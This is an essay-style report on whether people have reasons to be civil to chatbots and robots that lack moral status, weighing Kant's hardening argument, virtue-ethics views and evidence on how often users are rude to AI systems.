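# Reasons to treat AI systems civilly if they lack moral status

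## The question and the terms it uses

Chatbots, voice assistants and social robots answer people in ordinary language, and people thank them, give them orders and sometimes abuse them. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a machine could ever matter morally in its own right. A narrower question is whether people still have reasons to treat today's machines civilly if those machines do not matter in this way and so cannot be wronged. Civility means speaking and acting according to the norms of respectful dealing, from saying "please" to refraining from insult and cruelty.

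Suppose a man asks a chatbot to repair the formulas in a spreadsheet. It fails three times, apologising each time. He types that it is a useless idiot and closes the window. No one else ever sees the message, and the spreadsheet is no worse than it was. Who, if anyone, has a reason to object?

Episodes like this happen, but they make up a small share of what people type. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to label the user's tone in 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from two weeks in April and May 2026. About half the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, but the classifier rated the user rude in only 0.9% of all the conversations. The apologies in the example are also realistic. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan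 and He, 2026) studied English-language chats from 2023, taken from websites where visitors try out and compare models. A word-list detector flagged hostility in 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology from the assistant, against 1.66% of those that followed any other reply. The paper makes no causal claim, and a task that is going badly could easily produce both the apology and the anger.

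By assumption, the chatbot has not been wronged, and it is harder than it looks to find someone else who has. In *Duty, Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, Neil Jordan of the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics imagines a worker who loses her job to a humanoid robot and attacks it in a rage. She has wronged the robot's owners by damaging their property, and perhaps slighted the people who built it. The man with the spreadsheet has damaged no property. The remaining reasons for him to be civil concern the man himself, the people he will deal with later, and the insult's effect on the chatbot's next answer.

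### Moral status and indirect duties

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this means there are moral reasons, for the entity's own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. On many accounts, anyone who ignores those reasons without justification both acts wrongly and wrongs the entity. A being with moral status is called a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that can have obligations and be held responsible for breaking them. Some patients are not agents, and Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, gives newborns and animals as examples.

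Philosophers disagree about what confers moral status. A common candidate is sentience, which Flattery defines in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* as the capacity for conscious experiences of pleasure and pain, broadly construed. *Moral Status* ties the concept to having interests, so that things can go well or badly for a being. That would explain why paintings and cars lack moral status.

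People can have duties concerning things without moral status, such as paintings and cars. A direct duty is owed to the being that someone treats well or badly. An indirect duty concerns one thing but is owed to someone else. If Anna borrows a book from Ben, she ought not to scribble in it. The duty concerns the book, but she owes it to Ben, who can release her from it by saying he doesn't mind. Sebo (2022) draws the same contrast in *Moral Circle Explosion*: there may be a duty not to damage a person or a painting, but only the person matters for their own sake.

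People have long made arguments with the same structure about animals. Indirect theories, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls them, hold that animals warrant moral concern only through their relation to human beings. The best-known example is Kant's warning that cruelty to animals hardens people toward one another. Such reasons may justify treating a being *as if* it had moral status, but they do not show that it has any, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they are reasons to act for the sake of others.

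Ben's power to release Anna suggests a useful test for machines, since an indirect duty should lapse once everyone to whom it is owed has waived it. It isn't obvious whose permission the man would need to insult the chatbot. If he needs only his own, it is harder to call this a duty, because a duty that its bearer can waive at will is not very binding. It is safer to speak of reasons, which can be weak, can compete with other reasons and need not amount to an obligation.

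### Why precaution is a different argument

This report asks what reasons there are to treat AI systems civilly if they lack moral status. Some people are polite to chatbots because the systems might be conscious and a little kindness takes little effort. That argument merits consideration, but it relies on a possible direct duty to the system and so answers a different question.

The developed version is about policy more than manners. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, so companies should assess their systems and prepare policies. It does not claim that any system is a moral patient, and it warns that people could either harm systems that matter or devote care to systems that don't. Anthropic took a precaution of this sort in 2025 when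 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive chats (Jackson, 2025, *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*).

The weight precaution deserves depends on how likely the system is to matter morally, and estimates vary widely. Kaczmarek cites Sebo and Long, who tentatively put the chance of AI with moral standing by 2030 at one in a thousand, and a survey in which AI researchers gave a 1% chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25% chance that they would by 2034. Someone who accepts the 25% figure should take precaution far more seriously than someone who accepts one in a thousand. The reasons that concern the user's character or other people need not change with the estimate, and would still apply if the probability were zero and precaution gave no reason for civility.

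Indirect reasons are also more easily outweighed than direct ones. If a chatbot is a moral patient, its interests must be weighed in any decision that affects it. Kaczmarek accepts several indirect reasons but still holds that anyone forced to choose between saving a machine of unclear status and saving a sentient animal should save the animal.

### Courtesy, insult and cruelty

"Being nice to AI" runs together several kinds of conduct, and an argument for one may do nothing for the others.

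Using courteous words, refraining from insult and refraining from sustained cruelty are separate standards. Courteous words are the "please" and "thank you" that people add to a request. Leaving them out is not an insult. "Fix column C" is curt, and might grate between colleagues, but it contains no contempt. The man with the spreadsheet fails the second standard because he is insulting. He would fail the third if he spent his evenings degrading a companion chatbot because it pleads convincingly. Kaczmarek is concerned with this third kind of conduct when she asks what to think of a person who downloads an AI-girlfriend app simply to offend it.

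The figures on tone show why it matters whether civility means using courteous words or only avoiding insults. Shao and colleagues found that 81.5% of the conversations were blunt, meaning terse commands with no softening language. Another 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% polite and 0.4% deferential. So the typical user is neither courteous nor insulting. More than nine in ten of these conversations would meet a standard that only ruled out insults, but most would fail one that required courteous words. Justifying the stricter standard would require a much stronger argument than the observation that tormenting a lifelike robot is disturbing.

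The levels blend into each other over time. Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to bully a model into breaking its rules were most common in a user's first message, while the rate of insults, threats and similar hostility rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Designers also face different demands from a long campaign of abuse than from a single outburst. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) considers users who make a legitimate request but keep up the abuse, a problem that one angry line hardly raises. It distinguishes an assistant that sets a boundary and keeps helping from one that pauses or ends the exchange.

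### What happens to an insult inside a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, where earlier tokens affect how the model represents later ones. The model then gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

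Kaczmarek describes this as selecting the most statistically likely continuation. That is roughly right, but companies train their chatbots further after the first stage, on example dialogues and ratings of answers, so "likely" no longer means likely on the open internet. The input for each reply normally includes the conversation so far and any instructions the company has placed before it. If the man calls the chatbot a "useless idiot" and then asks it to try again, the insult is part of the text from which the model computes its next attempt.

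Rudeness could therefore change the answer even if the system feels nothing. In text written by people, hostile exchanges often go together with poor cooperation, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models reproduce this association from their training data. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) similarly says that models mirror patterns in the data rather than read social signals.

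The man in the example, however, closed the chat window. A chat does not ordinarily change the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. His insult can affect later answers only if the product saves notes for use in other conversations or the company trains on the transcript.

### Why people respond socially to machines

People who know they are using a machine still follow social rules with it. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) told a Stanford seminar that even sophisticated computer users did this in the laboratory when they judged a machine's performance. The talk's title became the name of a research programme. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), the programme found that people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender expectations to its cues and favoured it when it was on their "team", while denying that computers warranted social treatment.

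The best-known experiment relies on the fact that people tend to judge someone's work more kindly to their face. A desktop computer presented twenty facts about American culture, gave a twelve-question test and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated its performance on that same computer, and others on an identical one in the next room. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that the original 1994 study had ten people in each group. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if people were trying not to hurt the computer's feelings.

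Heyselaar then repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them, or that people now assume all computers share data and so were polite on both. A sample of twenty students can also produce a large gap by chance, so the original effect may have been small to begin with. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* reasonably predicts, but does not show, that the effect will still occur with chatbots, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer.

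Saying "thanks" to a chatbot is poor evidence that someone believes it has feelings. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, may explain it, but so may habit. The experiments show that people carry habits from their dealings with other people into their dealings with machines. Many of the arguments for civility depend on habits also carrying over from machines to people, which needs its own evidence.

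### Three kinds of reason, and what would support them

The first kind of reason concerns the user's character, and it comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. The causal version is that insulting machines makes a person more irritable or callous. To support it, researchers would have to follow people over time and show that those who began insulting machines changed in this way, compared with similar people who didn't. A finding that callous people insult chatbots more often would not be enough, since the callousness may have come first. The other version is that the insult already shows a fault, such as poor self-control, whatever its later effects. This version depends on an argument about what counts as a vice when there is no victim, and no experiment can settle it.

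The second kind of reason concerns effects on other people. The most important claim for the private case is spillover, a change in how someone treats people caused by their dealings with a machine. The right test would be to randomly assign people to treat a machine well or badly and then measure how they treat a person, preferably some days later and in a situation that requires some sacrifice. Measuring how people feel while watching a robot appear to suffer is a weaker substitute. Abuse can also have more immediate effects on a child who overhears it or, as Kaczmarek notes, on a person who is deeply attached to the machine. These effects are easier to establish, but they occur only if someone else is present or finds out, and in the example nobody else is present or learns of the abuse.

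Kaczmarek lists six reasons for civil treatment that do not depend on AI systems having moral status, and most fall under one of these two headings. The one that does not fit neatly is an aversion to symbolic violence in itself, even where it harms no one. It is closest to the second version of the argument from character and, like that version, needs a philosophical defence that data cannot provide.

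The third kind of reason concerns the system's own behaviour, since politeness might get better work out of it. This reason is prudential, at least until somebody else depends on the result, and it is the easiest to test. Researchers can hold a task fixed, vary only the politeness of the prompt, and compare the accuracy, length, cost and manner of the responses. They would have to repeat the comparison across tasks, languages and models, because *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the link between tone and quality is not stable across generations of models. If rude prompts reliably produced better answers, this reason would favour rudeness.

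## The argument from Kant: cruelty to machines may harden people toward humans

Philosophers who worry that cruelty to machines will coarsen people usually take their model from Immanuel Kant, who wrote about dogs and horses in the eighteenth century. The relevant texts are the *Lectures on Ethics*, which come from his students' notes, and *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which he published himself in 1797. According to Baranzke's *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), section 17 of the Doctrine of Virtue in *The Metaphysics of Morals* is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant authorised.

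### What Kant said about dogs, crystals and plants

In the lectures, Kant denies that people have any direct duties to animals. He imagines a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. The man violates no duty to the dog, since "the dog cannot judge", but he damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show toward other people. Kant reasons by analogy that a dog's long service resembles a human servant's, so a master who keeps the old dog until it dies is practising something he owes to people. Kant adds that a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

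Kant illustrates this with William Hogarth's engravings of 1751, which follow cruelty from a child who pinches an animal's tail, to a man who runs over a child with his cart, to murder. He also tells his students that England keeps butchers and doctors off juries because they are used to the sight of death. He thinks tender feelings develop in the same way, and he praises the philosopher Leibniz for putting a tiny worm back on its tree after studying it. When Kant says "We can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals," he treats cruelty as a sign of bad character, whereas in the rest of the passage he treats it as a cause.

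*The Metaphysics of Morals* extends the argument beyond animals. Kant argues that people who think they have duties to animals or plants have confused a duty *regarding* something with a duty *toward* it. He says that a taste for destroying beautiful things in nature that he counts as lifeless, such as crystals and plants, weakens a feeling that prepares people for morality, the pleasure of "loving something without any intention of using it". He considers cruelty to animals worse, because it dulls compassion for their suffering, and compassion helps people behave well toward one another. Kant still allows people to slaughter animals painlessly and to work them hard within their strength, but he condemns agonising experiments that serve mere curiosity. He even allows for gratitude to an old horse or dog, as if it had been a member of the household.

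The lectures treat duties about animals as indirect duties toward humanity, while the book treats them as duties that a person has to himself. If the duty is to himself, the man who insulted his chatbot might seem able to give himself permission. Kant would say he cannot, because he holds in his discussion of suicide that a person cannot authorise his own release from all obligation. Readers who find that hard to accept can use the argument in the lectures instead, since the people whom a hardened man will later treat badly have not waived their claims.

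Scholars also differ over how strict the duty is. Basaglia (2016), in *La ricezione dell'argomento kantiano per i doveri indiretti relativi agli animali*, calls respect for animals' sensitivity a perfect duty to oneself, which in Kant's scheme leaves no latitude. Flattery takes the duty to be imperfect, which leaves people some choice about how and when to fulfil it. If Flattery is right, a generally compassionate person can lapse once without breaching the duty.

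### The argument restated for machines

Kant's reasoning does not require the animal to have moral status, which is why it looks useful for machines. The robot version has three premises:

1. *Trigger.* Some machines trigger the responses that people and animals trigger, such as pity at signs of pain.
2. *Erosion.* Regularly mistreating those machines weakens dispositions on which people's treatment of one another depends.
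3. *Duty.* People ought to preserve those dispositions.

It follows that people ought not to habitually mistreat such machines. The duty premise is moral, but the trigger and erosion premises are empirical, and experiments could show either to be false.

Flattery's empirical premise is that people who regularly mistreat "sentient-like" robots, meaning robots that look and behave like sentient beings, become more likely to treat humans badly. He assumes the duty premise and regards the empirical one as the crucial claim.

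The erosion premise contains two claims: that people who mistreat machines come to react less to a machine's apparent distress, and that the same disposition governs how they react to a human's distress. If the two habits are separate, someone could get used to kicking robots and stay gentle with children. The blog post *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) defends the second claim for animals, arguing that people deal with a dog using the skills and habits they developed for dealing with other people. That is plausible for dogs, but the argument has to establish that it also holds for machines.

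The duty premise is easy to accept only if its demands are limited. Flattery notes that a rule against everything that makes people more likely to treat others badly would ban a third drink and high-stress jobs such as policing. He concludes that the argument can justify some protections for the most lifelike robots without justifying bans on everything risky. That seems right, but it counts against the more sweeping formulation he quotes from Anderson (2011). Anderson would require people to treat machines respectfully if there is "any chance" that they might treat humans worse otherwise, a standard that would also forbid the third drink.

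### Darling on law, Gerdes on character

The best-known use of the argument is in law. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, asked whether the law might give robotic companions limited protection, modeled on animal abuse laws. A version of the paper appeared in the book *Robot Law* in 2016. Her proposal was cautious. In a longer abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012), she calls debate about robots with human-like minds premature, says her analysis is descriptive, and makes legal protection depend on "societal demand".

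That phrase points to a separate argument, based on attachment. People protect some animals partly because they bond with them, whatever the animals' capacities, and they may come to want robots protected too. A law on this basis would respond to public feeling, so it would not need evidence that anyone becomes crueller. Darling also uses Kant's argument. Flattery quotes her 2016 version, in which treating animals inhumanely makes people inhumane, and this "logically extends" to robotic companions. The argument extends to robots only if the trigger and erosion premises are true of them, which logic alone cannot establish.

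Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports a talk in which Darling said that when someone reports animal abuse in a household, some American states also look for child abuse, because they worry that the two go together. She asked whether robot abuse might likewise be evidence of deeper problems. This is Kant's line about judging the heart, and it supports a different policy from the claim that cruelty hardens people. If robot abuse is only a symptom, a social worker might want to know about it, but banning it would not fix the underlying problem.

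A law of the kind Darling had in mind would protect robots even from their owners. Flattery points out that property law stops people from smashing a neighbour's robot but lets them smash their own. If the worry is how smashing a robot affects the person who does it, ownership is irrelevant, as it is under animal cruelty laws.

Anne Gerdes's *The Issue of Moral Consideration in Robot Ethics* (2015) focuses on character rather than legislation. Gerdes worries that cruelty to robots may corrupt the character of the person who inflicts it, and she looks to Kant's indirect duties for the basis of human obligations regarding robots. Federica Basaglia, in *Do Humans Have Duties towards Robots?*, groups her with philosophers who set aside whether robots are moral agents and ask whether they could be moral patients. Gerdes's version applies better to private conduct than Darling's does, since a person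 can have reason to protect his own character whether or not legislators should concern themselves with it.

### Robots do not suffer

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, reject the comparison between robots and animals because animals suffer and robots do not. They add that future robots will not suffer either, except in a metaphorical sense. People have a reason to be kind to a dog that they could never have with a robot, so conclusions about dogs do not apply to robots.

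Flattery replies that Kant's argument never rested on the dog's suffering. Kant accepted that animals feel but still denied that people owe them anything. The argument depends on the human's perception of pain. Someone who kicks stray dogs learns to ignore yelping and flinching, and someone who kicks a robot that yelps and flinches could learn the same thing. This answers the objection as far as it concerns moral status, but it does not show that people learn this equally well when they know that nobody is in pain.

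John Danaher goes further in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), arguing that behaviour is the best evidence of sentience, so a robot that behaved like a sentient animal should count as one. That would give people direct duties to such robots, which is a different argument from Kant's. On the worry that cruelty to robots carries over to people, Danaher thinks the animal analogy is unnecessary, because the question has to be settled by evidence about robots.

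Johnson and Verdicchio also doubt that even violence toward animals carries over to people. According to Danaher, they note that farmers and slaughterhouse workers do violence of a sort to animals without becoming violent toward people. Kant used butchers to make the opposite point. Neither example tests Kant's argument well, because it concerns people who ignore or enjoy distress they have no need to cause. A slaughterhouse worker kills for a purpose, often under rules meant to limit pain, and Kant himself permitted painless slaughter.

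### People can tell a machine from a person

A better objection is that people know robots aren't in pain, even when they look as if they are. A man who kicks a dog believes he is hurting it, but he doesn't believe this when he kicks a robot, so the two acts may affect his habits differently. Players of violent games, for example, kill hundreds of characters knowing that nobody dies.

Flattery answers that moral reactions follow appearances more closely than beliefs. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, which scrambles to stay upright. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although none thought Spot could suffer. Flattery also cites laboratory studies in which people showed empathy toward robots or hesitated to harm them. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, agree that the link between how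 people treat robots and their character need not depend on believing that robots feel. They imagine a robot that struggles, staggers, tries to flee and appeals to bystanders for help. Such a robot might provoke more pity or cruelty than any character in a book.

All of this supports the trigger premise but does very little to support the erosion premise. An angry reaction to the Spot video does not show that people who kick robots for fun will care less when a human falls over. People can suppress a reaction in one setting and keep it in others. For example, a surgeon learns to cut into a body without flinching, but few people expect her to be indifferent to a stabbing. Kant might have doubted this, since he was impressed by the story about doctors and juries.

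Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. He regards the research on violent games as inconclusive and prefers the comparison with cruelty to animals, because robots, like animals, have bodies. He concedes that the link between cruelty to animals and violence toward people may partly reflect an underlying trait, such as a lack of empathy, that causes both.

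A related objection comes from a principle that Flattery finds in the work of the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that abusing a robot can encourage the abuse of people only if the act represents abusing a person. Flattery replies that if people have moral reactions to robots without representing them as sentient, he thinks the principle is false. If people unconsciously represent robots as sentient, then abusing a robot meets the principle's condition whenever the robot is lifelike enough. The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because Sparrow's principle is about what makes later abuse more likely, and a person can have a moral reaction to a robot without later behaving any differently.

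### Kant was not writing about artefacts

Basaglia objects that section 17 does not cover robots. Kant writes there about animals and beautiful lifeless objects in nature, but does not mention artefacts. She still considers his argument a compelling basis for strict obligations regarding animals.

An easy reply to Flattery is that a defender of the robot argument need not be a strict Kantian. If mistreating robots hardens people, it does so whether or not Kant foresaw it. That is fair, but anyone who replies this way can no longer rely on Kant's authority and must defend the empirical premises without it.

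Basaglia's objection rests on more than the absence of a word, because each part of the passage describes a particular feeling and what damages it. Smashing crystals damages the capacity to love something without wanting to use it. People mostly want to use robots and chatbots, so these are odd things on which to practise that kind of love. Cruelty to animals damages compassion *for their suffering*, and a robot does not suffer. The defender has to add that compassion also responds to the look of suffering, which may well be true but is not in what Kant wrote.

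Kant argues briefly in the *Lectures on Ethics* that people ought not to destroy inanimate objects that still have some use, because somebody else may want them. This would cover destroying a robot, but the duty is to consider other people, and insulting a chatbot does not make it less useful to them.

### Cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog

Many readers think Kant gets animals badly wrong. An account of beating a dog that mentions only the beater's character and his future human victims leaves out the main thing, which is what he did to the dog. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer complained in the nineteenth century that Kant treated animals merely as practice for sympathy with humans. Baranzke notes that critics have also asked whether Kant would have had to allow cruelty to animals if it served an educational purpose.

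The dispute continues among Kant's admirers. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, argues that defenders who stress how much protection Kant's view gives animals in practice underestimate its differences from rival views such as animal rights. Allen Wood, in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature*, criticises Kant's reasoning about animals but defends his wider theory and most of his conclusions.

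Most of this objection does not apply to machines. If a chatbot cannot be wronged, an account is not incomplete for leaving out a wrong to the chatbot. When philosophers complain that indirect rights treat robots as mere instruments for human good, Flattery similarly replies that they are presupposing that robots matter in themselves, which defenders of the argument deny. So Kant's reasoning arguably fits machines better than it fits the animals he had in mind.

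But most people find Kant's conclusion about dogs obviously correct largely because dogs suffer, and the robot argument has to rely on the hardening claim alone. The point about educational cruelty also applies here, since the argument supports civility only if mistreating machines makes people treat humans worse. If shouting at a chatbot for five minutes made a tired father more patient with his children, the argument would give him a reason to shout.

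### Why supporters should want fewer such machines

Protecting lifelike robots is a roundabout way to protect people, as Johnson and Verdicchio argued in 2018. If cruelty to humanoid robots turns out to make people crueller, they wrote, society could restrict what people do to the robots. It could instead require robots to be designed to look less human and show no signs of suffering, an option it doesn't have with animals.

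Flattery defends the argument against most of its critics but reaches much the same conclusion. Under his principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", designers should, other things being equal, make the robots people deal with appear as little sentient as possible. He says anyone who accepts the argument should prefer this by default, because having fewer lifelike robots would reduce the risk more effectively than passing laws to protect them. Granting rights to machines would also, he argues, be a novel and contentious change that would itself do some harm to social stability.

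This is a stronger requirement than honesty about what a machine is. Flattery contrasts it with a rule proposed by Margaret Boden and colleagues, which says that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and that their machine nature should be transparent. A see-through panel exposing the circuits would satisfy that rule but not Flattery's, because he thinks people react to a whimpering robot even when they can see the wiring. Flattery is concerned with involuntary reactions to the appearance of sentience, so his principle does not forbid something just because people might grow fond of it. Some owners treat robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and in the 1970s people kept pet rocks.

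Other reasons can override the principle. A lifelike robot might provide health care that a plainer one could not, or help some people improve their behaviour. Danaher also doubts that the design rule is practical, because people anthropomorphise almost anything that seems to act on its own, which is close to what makes something a robot. Taken far enough, the rule would mean not building robots. He also thinks designers should test milder measures, such as having a robot periodically remind people that it feels nothing, before relying on them.

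### From lifelike robots to text chatbots

Flattery has in mind machines with bodies that look and act like people or animals. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025), which presumes by default that AI systems are not conscious, also discusses its remaining worry about mistreatment in terms of humanoid robots. A text chatbot has no body or face to show distress. Flattery also answered the comparison with games by appealing to embodiment, since he thought a physical robot would seem more sentient than a character on a screen. By that measure a chatbot is closer to a game character than to a dog, so his defense of the argument for robots weakens it for chatbots.

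Another difference between games and chatbots, according to Love of All Wisdom's *Should we be polite to AIs* (2026), is that a player of a violent game acts as a character in a setting far removed from ordinary life. A person questioning a chatbot speaks as himself, with no role to leave afterwards. He is usually asking about the world he lives in, and might send the same words to a friend or colleague. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) similarly observe in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that people's behaviour toward chatbots often resembles how moral agents treat one another, and that designers seem to encourage this deliberately.

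So the trigger premise may hold for chatbots in an altered form. A chatbot triggers the horror of causing pain less than it triggers habits of conversation, such as patience with a mistake, readiness to accept an apology, and restraint when annoyed. Losing some of these habits would be less serious than losing the aversion to causing pain. But people use them many times a day, and anyone rude to a chatbot would be practising bad habits on the same keyboard they use to write to colleagues. For chatbots, then, the argument predicts a smaller harm that could come about more directly. Evidence that people pity a staggering robot would not confirm this prediction, which differs from the one about robots.

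Kant's wording gives limited support for extending his argument to machines. In the lectures he says that people have duties regarding animals whose acts resemble human acts *and* spring from the same principles. A chatbot's apology resembles a human one more closely than anything a dog does, but it is much less clear that the apology springs from the same principles. A defender can drop the second condition and say that resemblance is enough to shape human habits, but that again goes beyond Kant.

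Companion chatbots are the nearest case to the robots that Flattery describes. The Prindle Institute discusses men who write cruel and demeaning messages to the artificial companion app Replika, and asks whether this is any different from shouting insults into the void. One difference is that the chatbot replies. If it replies as if hurt, it appears distressed, as a robot does when it flinches, and a user who carries on is practising ignoring signs of distress. A company could apply the design principle here by training its chatbot to acknowledge abuse without pleading or acting wounded.

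### From cruelty to mere rudeness

The erosion premise describes a person who feels a pang and repeatedly overrides it until it weakens. As a rough test, then, the argument covers conduct that causes such a pang. *Should we be polite to chatbots?* applies the worry to "needless hostility to a chatbot", on the grounds that it matters that rudeness should feel rude. An insult can pass this test, because many people would feel at least a little uncomfortable typing one. A curt request like "Fix column C" does not, because most users feel nothing when they leave out "please" and so have no reaction to wear down.

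Someone could also defend courteous words to AI systems on the grounds of habit. A person who writes terse commands to an AI all day may start writing to colleagues the same way. This is possible, but it concerns phrasing and has little to do with compassion. The harm to a colleague would also be slight, and the habit would be easy to correct once the colleague complained.

Kant's permissions also fit this division. He allowed people to work animals hard, and in his lectures he thought that even vivisection could be justified by its aim, but that cruelty for sport could not. A terse command saves time, while calling a chatbot a useless idiot usually serves no purpose. Kant's remark about gratitude to an old horse or dog is the one passage that comes close to requiring courtesy, and a user might see a parallel in thanking an assistant that has helped him for years. But the purpose of such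 gratitude is to maintain a disposition, and someone who thanks the people around him every day already does that.

The man with the broken spreadsheet typed only one insult. Flattery's conditional is about people who regularly treat machines badly, and it concerns robots far more lifelike than a chat window. On this argument, he did very little wrong by sending a single message. He would have more reason to stop if he typed insults most evenings and noticed that he no longer felt anything when he did.

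## Arguments from virtue and respect, and arguments against courtesy to machines

Kant's warning that cruelty hardens people does not apply to machines if abusing them never changes how anyone behaves. Some philosophers think the abuse would still reflect badly on the abuser or express disrespect for human beings. Others think it is a mistake to be courteous to machines at all.

Two cases help compare these views. A novelist writing a scene in which a man humiliates his wife asks a chatbot to play the wife. She types the husband's lines to find out which sound true. Another user, the tormentor, sets up the same exchange and types the same lines because he enjoys making the chatbot beg. Suppose that neither user shows the conversation to anyone or ever treats a person differently because of it.

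### Forming a character and revealing one

Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, distinguish two arguments from virtue ethics, the Aristotelian tradition that centres morality on character. The cultivation claim is that mistreating robots gradually makes people cruel, and the expression claim is that doing so already shows a vice. Similarly, a single lie can be a dishonest act even though it may do almost nothing to make someone a dishonest person.

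The cultivation claim has been popular with critics of voice assistants. Miyahara and Shimizu cite Cappuccio and colleagues, who worry that a voice assistant never judges or questions its user, and that people who get used to always being in charge may become self-indulgent and lose some of their empathy. This argument resembles Kant's and needs the same kind of evidence.

It also does not easily distinguish the novelist from the tormentor. She may type far more abuse than he does over months of work on her book, so if repetition causes the damage, she is at greater risk. A defender could reply that she is practising writing while he is practising cruelty. That seems right, but then the difference lies in their motives, which are the subject of the expression claim.

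Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, prefers the expression claim partly for tactical reasons. Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography affect behaviour, and he describes two camps that scorn each other. An argument that relies on such effects will persuade only people who already believe in them. But he points out that roboticists can't comfortably dismiss the effects, since anyone who wants robots to teach children assumes that what people learn from robots carries over to other settings.

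### Sparrow's asymmetry

Sparrow's central claim is that "only a cruel person would take pleasure in 'torturing' a robot." He imagines a man who beats a lifelike robot dog while it cowers and cries, and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. In another example, a man speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it.

The butlers are the better example because most people would call the owner racist without supposing that either robot suffers, or that he will treat any person worse than he does now. His conduct expresses an attitude toward real people. A chatbot version would be a user who is civil to an assistant when it has a man's voice and abusive to it when it has a woman's.

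Sparrow then considers an owner who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it gently. He finds nothing to admire in this. He concludes that people can show real vices in how they treat robots but, with rare exceptions, not real virtues.

If Sparrow is right, his argument gives people a reason not to torment machines, but no reason to say "please" to them.

Sparrow defends the asymmetry in two ways. First, people are sensibly more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice, because there are more ways to be bad than good and overlooking a vice does more damage than overlooking a virtue. Second, people judge failed attempts to harm differently from failed attempts to help. Attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt is hopeless, but a hopeless attempt to help makes people doubt that the helper really cared. Attempts to be cruel or kind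 to a robot are both bound to fail, but failure detracts much more from the kindness.

The comparison with attempted murder fits only a person who mistakenly believes that the machine can suffer. An incompetent murderer believes that his victim can die and tries to kill him, whereas someone who torments a chatbot knowing that it cannot suffer isn't trying to hurt anyone.

If someone who torments a chatbot is not attempting to cause real suffering, the remaining objection is to the pleasure he takes in it. Sparrow accepts that this objection extends well beyond robots. He holds that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical, and he thinks a reader who pores over true accounts of rape and murder may be vicious. People who like horror films will want to resist this. A more modest version would object only to enjoying the suffering *as suffering*. Most horror viewers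 enjoy the suspense, the plot or the relief when the film ends, whereas the tormentor wants the chatbot to beg and would be bored if it seemed unbothered by his insults.

The modest version gives no reason to criticize the novelist. She may be pleased when a cruel line works, but only because it suits the scene, and she would cut it if the scene needed the husband to be gentle. The boundary is not sharp, since she could find that she has started to enjoy the cruelty itself, and the tormentor could say that he is writing a novel too. Their transcripts might be identical. The expression claim is therefore a poor basis for a company's rules about abuse, because a company sees only the transcript, but a person can still reasonably ask what his own behavior expresses.

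### Does kindness need a real recipient?

Sparrow's other defence of the asymmetry relies on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the understanding that lets a good person act well in a particular situation. It includes knowing what is good for human beings and how the world works. Kindness aims at someone's welfare, and a wise person does not direct it at a robot because they know the robot has no welfare to improve. Vice does not require this understanding, so a person can be truly cruel to a robot even though it has no welfare to harm.

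Sparrow allows two exceptions. Someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be responding out of concern for dogs, and the wince is then a sign of kindness. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal may also be acting kindly. Sparrow thought in 2020 that such mistakes would rarely last more than a moment, but he was writing about robots with bodies. His claim is much less likely to hold for text, where a person can exchange messages with a customer service agent without knowing whether it is human. The ordinary reasons for courtesy apply in that situation, because the agent might be a person.

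Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice also requires knowledge. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to know what would count as harm and how to cause it. If a wrong or missing recipient prevents kindness from being real, it should do the same for cruelty.

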